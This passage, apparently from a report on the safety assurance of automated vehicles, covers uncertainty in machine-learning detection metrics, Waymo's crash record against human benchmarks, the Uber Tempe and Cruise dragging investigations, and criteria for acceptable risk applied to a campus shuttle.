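All these methods start from a count of failures, which is correct only if somebody notices every failure. For a learned component that detects pedestrians, the count usually comes from images in which people have marked each pedestrian by hand, and recall is the share of marked pedestrians that the component finds. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) reports that industry has not agreed on which methods are enough to evaluate such components, so a safety argument must also justify how failures are counted.

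Suppose the images contain 10,000 pedestrians, but the labellers overlook 100 who are half hidden. The component misses 50 of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians, for a recall of 99.5%. If it also misses the 100 hidden ones, which is likely since they are hard to see, its true recall is 98.5%. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) recommends a similarly pessimistic assumption, that a labelling error hides a real failure.

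Unrepresentative data can have an equally large effect. A component might find 99.7% of pedestrians by day and 95.7% at night. If 5% of the test images show night scenes, the measured recall is again 99.5%. If the vehicle meets 20% of its pedestrians at night in service, the overall recall in service is 98.9%.

Often nobody knows how many labels are wrong or how the data differ from the street. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, propose discounting the measured result by the degree of trust in the data. The part that engineers don't trust counts as a coin toss, half success and half failure. Take a component with a measured recall of 99.5% on 100,000 pedestrians and a target of 98%. If engineers put 99.5% trust in the labels and 99% in the choice of images, the calculation is:

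```
Combined trust             0.995 × 0.99    =   0.985
Trusted part of the recall 0.985 × 99.5%   =  98.01%
Untrusted part             0.015 × 50%     =   0.75%

Recall after the allowance                 =  98.76%
```

The component still appears to meet its target, but the allowance also makes the result much less certain. The 95% range now starts at about 96%, which is below the target. Testing on only about 130 pedestrians with perfectly reliable data would leave as much uncertainty.

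Herd and Burton applied the method to a neural network they had trained to recognise traffic signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing for the small number of signs put the lower limit on recall at 95.6%. Allowing also for how well the network's reported confidence matched its accuracy reduced the limit to 94%. The limit fell to 91% if the test images covered 99% of the relevant combinations of conditions, such as fog on a wet road, and to 70% if they covered 90%.

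These limits are less exact than they look. Counting distrust as a coin toss is a convention, and Herd and Burton say further work must establish how well their ranges match the real statistical uncertainty. The degree of trust is also often a judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the approach to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106. With so many cones, the sample size contributes almost no uncertainty, so the method adds more to account for what engineers don't know about the quality of the data.

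The calculation is more useful for deciding what to do next. For the pedestrian detector, testing on a million pedestrians instead of 100,000 would leave the lower limit at about 96%. If having a second team check the labels and the choice of images raised the combined trust from 98.5% to 99.5%, the limit would rise to about 98.2%, just above the target.

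## Crash records of deployed fleets

A fleet's crash record comes from public roads, so its value doesn't depend on how closely a test resembles real driving. It measures the outcome people care about, which is whether anyone gets hurt. It also covers hazards that nobody listed, because a crash counts even if nobody foresaw its cause. And it reflects the whole operation, including the maintenance crews and remote staff whom a simulation of the driving software leaves out. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which is plenty for conclusions about injuries and answers the earlier objection that no fleet had driven far enough.

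### Waymo's own figures

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the five areas it serves. It compares this estimate with the number of crashes its own vehicles were in, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
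| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals here assume the human rate is exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from junctions, where Waymo had 15 such crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 for Waymo against an expected 169 for human drivers, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's peer-reviewed study at 56.7 million miles, found a similar gain at junctions, with 96% fewer injury crashes (interval 87% to 99%). Waymo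 did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the study's 11 crash types.

### Independent checks and missing mileage

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller but still large reduction in crash rate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that operators must send to the US road safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure comes from two crashes.

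Insurance claims can be used to check safety without relying on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study in collaboration with Waymo.

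Such comparisons are mostly impossible for other US operators, because they publish little or no mileage. Early figures from San Francisco suggest that we shouldn't assume their crash rates are as low as Waymo's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023, had a higher crash rate than Waymo, although neither had driven much more than a million miles.

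*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless vehicles and human drivers have, which doesn't require the missing mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This comparison doesn't measure how often vehicles crash, so a fleet with the same mix of crashes as Waymo could have ten times as many.

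These analyses cover only road vehicles, and none includes the robotaxi fleets in China, because the US reporting rules don't apply there. Comparable evidence would be hard to get from a small fleet of any kind. For example, the campus shuttle covers about 54,000 miles a year, and human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about an 80% chance of driving that far without an injury crash.

### How analysts build the human benchmark

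Waymo's benchmark starts from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. Its analysts keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary within a city. They then raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the analysts can't adjust for time of day because the mileage figures are annual averages.

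Changing these steps changes the result:

| Calculation | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| As published | 82% |
| No allowance for unreported crashes | 74% |
| Human crashes counted once each, instead of once per vehicle | 68% |
| Both changes | 53% |

Leaving out the allowance is defensible, but counting each human crash once is a mistake. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that also crashes after 100 miles has done equally well, but would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

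The choice of area matters even more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. They took the wider urban area, did not weight it by where Waymo drives and added nothing for unreported crashes. They also left out minor injuries that people would probably not have reported, which lowered Waymo's rate too. The two estimates of the reduction, 90% and 76%, are therefore closer together than the benchmarks are. Waymo's benchmark can also change between updates. For serious injuries in San Francisco, it was 0.44 per million miles in the figures to March 2026 and 0.39 in those to June, by which time the service area had grown.

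Analysts must also decide which of the robotaxis' crashes count. The IIHS data show how much depends on this:

| Waymo's driverless crashes included | Number | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes in the sample | 372 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might report | 64 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly report | 25 | 88% lower |

The top row compares all robotaxi crashes, even those that only leave a scratch, with human crashes serious enough for a police report, so it isn't a useful measure of safety. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row to be cautious, but their method still relies on the operators' own accounts. When Jang had a language model make similar judgements, it rated 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment too minor to report, because the accounts didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this particular error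 by taking airbag deployments from a separate field.

Raw totals can also mislead. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crash count in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. In June 2025, the regulator raised the damage threshold for reporting, a change that Waymo (2025) marks in its release notes. A fall in the total since then may only reflect the new threshold. Operators must still report injuries and airbag deployments.

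### Whether the mileage is enough for a claim about deaths

In the areas and years of the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six in the distance Waymo has driven. Whether this supports a claim about deaths depends on how many fatal crashes Waymo's cars were in. The table extends the 3/n bound to small counts:

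| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate still plausible, as a share of the human rate | Claim at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | At least 50% lower |
| 1 | 79% | At least 21% lower |
| 2 | 105% | None |
| 3 | 130% | None |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. It reports three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo was still waiting for a police report on another. A single crash could therefore change whether the claim holds.

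The human death rate is uncertain too. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Deaths are rarer at low speeds, so a benchmark matched to Waymo's streets would probably be lower. With the national rate that RAND used, even a record without deaths would need 275 million miles to be statistically significant, slightly more than Waymo has driven. Waymo says it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths.

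### New cities, roads, vehicles and software

A crash record describes the conditions in which the fleet drove. Waymo's record in Atlanta is some evidence that its safety carries over to a new city. After 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported a statistically significant 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The figures to June include no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 in that distance and would have a 15% chance of having none.

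None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in it. Waymo also excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS areas happen there. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies.

The vehicles in a fleet also change. Waymo has asked California's regulator to let it add a new model, the Ojai, to a driverless fleet that uses the Jaguar I-PACE. Years of driving in the Jaguar can support a claim about driving decisions that both models share, but they can't show that the Ojai's brakes and sensors are free of new faults.

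Waymo's headline figures also pool all software versions. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes and stayed in service for six weeks. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace that The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) gives for early 2026, the fleet would have about 32 injury crashes in that time instead of 16. Waymo could notice the increase by looking at those weeks alone, but the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Serious injuries would be even harder to track, since at the past rate one would occur about every 90 million miles, or every five months.

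### Risks and harms that an average can hide

A fleet can have a lower overall crash rate and still pose a higher risk to some people. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures are much more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 65. Risk can also be higher in some conditions. Jang describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that found automated vehicles less likely to crash in most matched situations but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. That study mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so it can't show whether robotaxis have this weakness.

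Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars with nobody inside. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang studied several operators and estimates that unoccupied vehicles account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars don't explain most of the improvement.

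Empty robotaxi trips add traffic, and a crash rate per mile doesn't account for the extra miles. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit. Its figures support a stronger claim, that each mile of human driving would have to be replaced by about 5.6 robotaxi miles before injury crashes increased.

These comparisons omit other harms. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data on human drivers also omit them. The comparison would not count an injury to a cyclist who swerves around a stopped robotaxi and falls. The Verge Today notes that incidents such as a blocked ambulance rarely appear in crash data either. Waymo's approval process does consider some of these harms. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate criterion for improper stops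 and stranded vehicles, which includes the delays they cause to others.

### Approving the first vehicles

A driverless vehicle has to be approved before it has a crash record without a driver. From January 2019 to September 2020, Waymo's cars drove 65,000 miles without a driver around Phoenix and had one collision. Human drivers, at Waymo's current benchmark rate for the city, would have had an 88% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash, so the record was almost no evidence about injury risk.

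*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) draws mainly on 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers in 2019. To estimate what would have happened without those drivers, Waymo's engineers simulated what the software would have done after each takeover and, where necessary, how other road users would have reacted. This added 29 simulated contacts to the 18 real ones. The estimate depended on models of how quickly people brake and swerve, which a crash record does not need.

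Favarò and colleagues separate the prediction that justifies a release from the crash record that later confirms it. Each major change also needs a prediction, since a fleet has no record with software it hasn't yet used. If a developer's predictions for its last five releases proved accurate, its prediction for the sixth is more credible. Outsiders can check this only if the developer publishes its predictions before each release. Favarò and colleagues describe Waymo's criteria but leave out the numerical targets.

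## Accidents and incidents that safety arguments had not covered

A fleet's crash record gives the rate at which people get hurt, but little information about how it happens. Accident investigators reconstruct single events, sometimes to a hundredth of a second, and their reports often contain enough detail to identify which claim in a safety argument was false or missing.

### The death in Tempe

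On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road had street lights, and the nearest crossing was 380 feet away. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

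| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Software classes her as an unknown object that will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
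| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer round it; a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Wait ends; software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator turns the wheel |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. But the software discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The car reported no sensor or system failures, so the hazard came from a functional insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

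Uber had added the one-second wait because it feared the car would brake violently for false alarms. The operator got no alert until the wait was over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. According to a rough calculation that ignores any delay in the brakes, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph without the wait. With the faster build-up that Uber introduced after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

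The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

With that safeguard gone, Uber's argument depended on the claim that the operator would watch the road and intervene. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also found that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber had reason to doubt its claim, because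 it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Yet supervisors seldom reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, and about five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB traced these decisions to an inadequate safety culture. The division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, despite having no experience in doing so. Investigators therefore had no written safety case to criticise, unlike the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

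Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from crossings, and operators said they met such pedestrians routinely. But investigators quoted in Fortune (2019) found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The missing claim was that the software would recognise these pedestrians and predict where they were going.

Experience on the route could not replace that claim. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Even if all those trips had used the same software and caused no deaths, the 3/n bound would have supported only a rate of at most one death in about 17,000 trips.

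Uber responded by simulating the crash with newer software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would avoid other crashes, because the engineers knew which crash it had to avoid. Other changes should help more widely: the software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes, Volvo's emergency braking stays on, and a camera alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

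### The second manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a road in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports Cruise had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

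| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses steady track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
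| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the vehicle |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, which, according to Cruise, made the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. The car stopped early only because the software detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet.

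Pulling over was a safety measure meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Cruise's argument included the claim that getting out of traffic after a collision makes people safer, which is false if someone is under the car. The software had no reliable way to check for this. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this hazard also came from a functional insufficiency.

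The robotaxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. If it had waited five seconds, remote staff would have been connected before it moved, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) notes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging. But a waiting car blocks the road, and Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed the designers to make the car move quickly. If so, a remedy for one hazard helped to create a worse one. Engineers can easily miss such a connection when they analyse hazards one at a time.

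It is disputed whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the woman. Cruise called the impact unavoidable. Exponent calculated that braking as she entered the lane would have prevented it, though few human drivers could react in under 0.8 seconds. Koopman points to an earlier moment, when she first walked across the robotaxi's lane and it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. He also thinks that a collision with a pedestrian in the next lane should itself have been a warning.

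Cruise's staff handled the aftermath badly. The remote team saw and heard the dragging, but the company first classified the event as a minor collision, and its crisis team took about six hours to work out what had happened. Koopman found no sign that anybody at Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander called them.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that staff played or tried to play the full video for officials but did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in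 *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later admitted giving the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a false report to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. In a separate order, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty.

Cruise accepted the law firm's conclusions, replaced several leaders and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. But it had kept its driverless cars on the road for three weeks after the crash, until California suspended its permit. The chief executive had justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event. Claim 3 of the campus shuttle's argument is that the other claims stay true in service. It needs evidence about the brakes, and also evidence that the operator will recognise a dangerous event and stop the vehicles if necessary.

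### Emergency scenes, power cuts and school buses

The San Francisco Fire Department's 74 reports of interference describe a hazard that crash counts mostly leave out. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape down a street, and one that collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, injuring a passenger. They use these incidents to argue for a wider definition of safety. The developers' arguments lacked a claim that a vehicle will recognise an emergency scene, stay out of it and get out of the way when asked.

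The problem has continued since Cruise shut down. In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that driverless vehicles had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Developers had until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). The US transport department called a vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders "a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*).

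Robotaxis can also obstruct a city when something they all depend on fails, as happened when the concert overloaded the phone network. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that a surge of these requests caused delays.

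A hypothetical example shows why ordinary operation gives little warning of this. If each of 300 cars needs one minute of remote help every ten hours, the fleet makes 30 requests an hour, which keeps one person busy half the time. If a power cut causes all 300 cars to request help at once, five people need an hour to answer them. The claim that remote staff will be available may therefore be false for simultaneous requests even if it is well supported for separate ones.

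Waymo's failures around school buses show a different weakness, in the evidence that repairs work. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus is letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove round a stopped bus in Atlanta, and Waymo recalled its software that December. The company said nobody had been injured. The school district in Austin had reported further violations after an earlier software update, so the claim that the update solved the problem was false.

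A repair needs its own test. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired cars fail at no more than one in 1,000 stopped buses, a developer needs 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a failure. A few weeks without a failure in one city may not include that many encounters.

Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed. Construction changes a road that the software may have handled correctly the day before, so a safety argument must include the claim that the vehicle will notice the change.

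### A ship that steered by an estimate

The NTSB's Tempe report cites an older example of automation going wrong while people watched, the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*. In June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that followed a planned route, with officers on watch. It was much less autonomous than a robotaxi, since the crew remained responsible for navigation.

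Soon after departure, the cable to the satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed, which leaves out drift from wind and currents, and the autopilot kept steering by that estimate. About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was injured. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, their training and the design of the bridge equipment.

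A loose cable is an ordinary fault that any competent fault analysis could list. The false claim was that somebody or something would notice it. The receiver showed the change only in small letters on its own display, and the autopilot was not designed to check for that signal. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they used figures from the same receiver, so each check repeated the error. Claim 1c in the shuttle's argument, that no single fault disables detection or braking unnoticed, needs a check that the same fault does not affect.

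### Missing counts, incomplete reports and hindsight

One well-documented case proves that a hazard exists and can show how it arises, but it is very weak evidence of how common the hazard is. If a fleet has one such accident over a known distance, the expected number over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Often the distance or the number of opportunities for an accident or incident is missing too. Koopman and Widen report that 11 of the fire department's 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small district with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Without knowing how often robotaxis encountered emergency crews there, nobody can tell whether they behaved worse in that district or encountered them more often.

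Investigators also see a skewed selection of events. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists completed investigations of crashes, so it would not include a stranded car that delays an ambulance. Behaviour that attracts attention when it causes severe harm may also go unnoticed when it does not. If the woman in San Francisco had fallen clear of the car, few people would have cared that it pulled over after misjudging a collision. Developers can correct for this by searching their own logs for every time a vehicle moved off after a collision, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would also let them count how often it happens, which they cannot do from a single accident.

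Studies of crash records depend on companies' accounts, which can leave out important facts. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. An analyst who relied on them would have recorded that another driver threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path, but would have missed the dragging, which was the more important hazard. Cruise later amended four of its reports.

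The commissioned investigations also have limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and both its report and Exponent's excluded safety engineering practices. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. Koopman, who had to rely on both reports, recommends assuming they show Cruise in the best possible light. Findings that count against Cruise, such as the finding that earlier braking would have avoided the impact, are therefore more credible than those that excuse it.

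Hindsight is harder to correct for, because any accident looks predictable once somebody has drawn up the timeline. Cruise staff had some reason to call the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical", since hardly anyone would have listed a Nissan throwing a woman into the next lane. But a developer did not need to foresee that crash to require that a car locate any injured person before it moves again. Hindsight matters even less in the Tempe case, because Uber was already training its operators for the hazard that its software did not allow for.

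A fair test of a missing claim is whether the developer could have written it without knowing the details of the accident. A general claim of this kind is also more useful to other operators than one specific to the accident. The campus shuttle will probably never encounter the same sequence of events as in San Francisco, but its operator could require it to stay where it is after any contact until a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The operator would then have to show that a shuttle stopped on the crossing doesn't block the only route for an ambulance.

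## How safe is safe enough, and for whom

The top claim for the campus shuttle is that it is "acceptably safe", but nobody can judge whether the evidence is sufficient until the argument defines "acceptably". The argument therefore needs an acceptance criterion, a stated condition that the residual risk (the risk left after all safety measures are in place) must meet before the system may operate. Testing alone cannot settle what is acceptable. For example, after a collision the shuttle could stay put or clear the way for an ambulance, and no test can determine which of the two risks matters more.

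The law doesn't always set a clear threshold for how safe is safe enough. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found no explicit definition of safety in the UN, EU, German and British rules they examined. The German rules contradict each other. Under one provision, officials withdraw a permit if hazards to life "cannot be ruled out", which, taken literally, would ban every vehicle. Another allows the general risk of local traffic, and the rules on test cases require evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones.

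### Five criteria applied to the shuttle

Suppose engineers estimate that the shuttle will kill one person every 200 years on a campus of 20,000 people. The average risk per person is then 1 / (200 × 20,000), or 0.25 in a million per year. Suppose also that the old campus bus would have killed one person every 150 years.

*Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) explains GAMAB, MEM and ALARP, three criteria from the railway industry. The table adds the two most common criteria in the car industry.

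| Criterion | Test | Result for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Society does not judge the risk unacceptable in its context | Depends on who judges |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than with human drivers | Pass, compared with the old bus |
| At least as good as existing systems (GAMAB, from the French) | No more risk than the system it replaces | Pass, compared with the old bus |
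| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | Adds at most a twentieth of the natural death risk of a ten-year-old, or about 2.5 in a million per year | Pass, at a tenth of the limit |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth | Depends on what else the operator could do |

The two comparisons with the bus depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the shuttle has emergency braking, which the bus lacked, and a human driver in the same new vehicle would kill only one person in 300 years. The automated driver is then more dangerous than the human driver, but the better brakes hide this. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls this a risk subsidy. It also reports that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest,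 so a comparison that ignores road type could make a vehicle look several times safer than it is.

MEM limits the risk to each individual, which can be much higher than the average. If half the shuttle's risk falls on 40 gardeners who work beside the route, each of them faces a risk of about 63 in a million per year, 25 times the limit.

Junietz and colleagues cite an upper ALARP limit of about 100 in a million per year, roughly the risk of dying on the road, and a lower limit of 0.1 in a million, roughly the risk of being struck by lightning. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk as long as the expense or inconvenience is reasonable. The operator should slow vehicles to 15 km/h at the crossing because this delays passengers by only a few seconds. Gates that cost £20,000 a year and halve the original risk would save one life in 400 years, and somebody has to decide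 whether £8 million per life is too much.

Absence of unreasonable risk is the prevailing criterion in the US and the EU. ISO 26262 refers to "valid societal moral concepts" for judging which risks are unreasonable, and sets no numerical threshold. Under the UN and EU rules reviewed by Nolte and colleagues, risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver.

Meeting a criterion doesn't guarantee that people will accept the system. According to Junietz and colleagues, people tolerate much more risk from activities they choose and benefit from than from those imposed on them. The shuttle's passengers, who chose to board it, may therefore accept more risk from it than the pedestrians at the crossing, who had no say.

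### Half the deaths, but twice as many pedestrians

Koopman and Widen imagine a driving system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose this happens in a region of 10 million people when automated cars replace all the others:

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

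Whether the automated cars are acceptable depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Total deaths fall by half |
| GAMAB | Pass | The overall risk is lower than before |
| MEM | Fail | The average risk is 5 in a million per year, twice the limit |
| ALARP | Undecided | The developer must first show that preventing more deaths would cost too much |
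| Absence of unreasonable risk, as in the UN and EU rules | Undecided | Careful human drivers might cause more or fewer than 50 deaths |
| No group may face a higher risk | Fail | Pedestrian deaths double |

The cars pass the first two tests because those tests count total deaths, and 70 fewer deaths among other people outweigh 20 more among pedestrians. Human drivers fail MEM by an even wider margin than the cars do, so a region that relied on MEM alone would reject the safer system and keep the more dangerous one. MEM is better suited to a new source of risk than to a replacement for an old one.

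The last test comes from a 2020 European Commission report on ethics, which Koopman and Widen cite. It reflects that the people who gain from the change are mostly not the people it harms. A count of deaths isn't enough to apply this test, because if people in the region also walked twice as far, the risk per kilometre walked would be unchanged.

### Safety as a set of constraints

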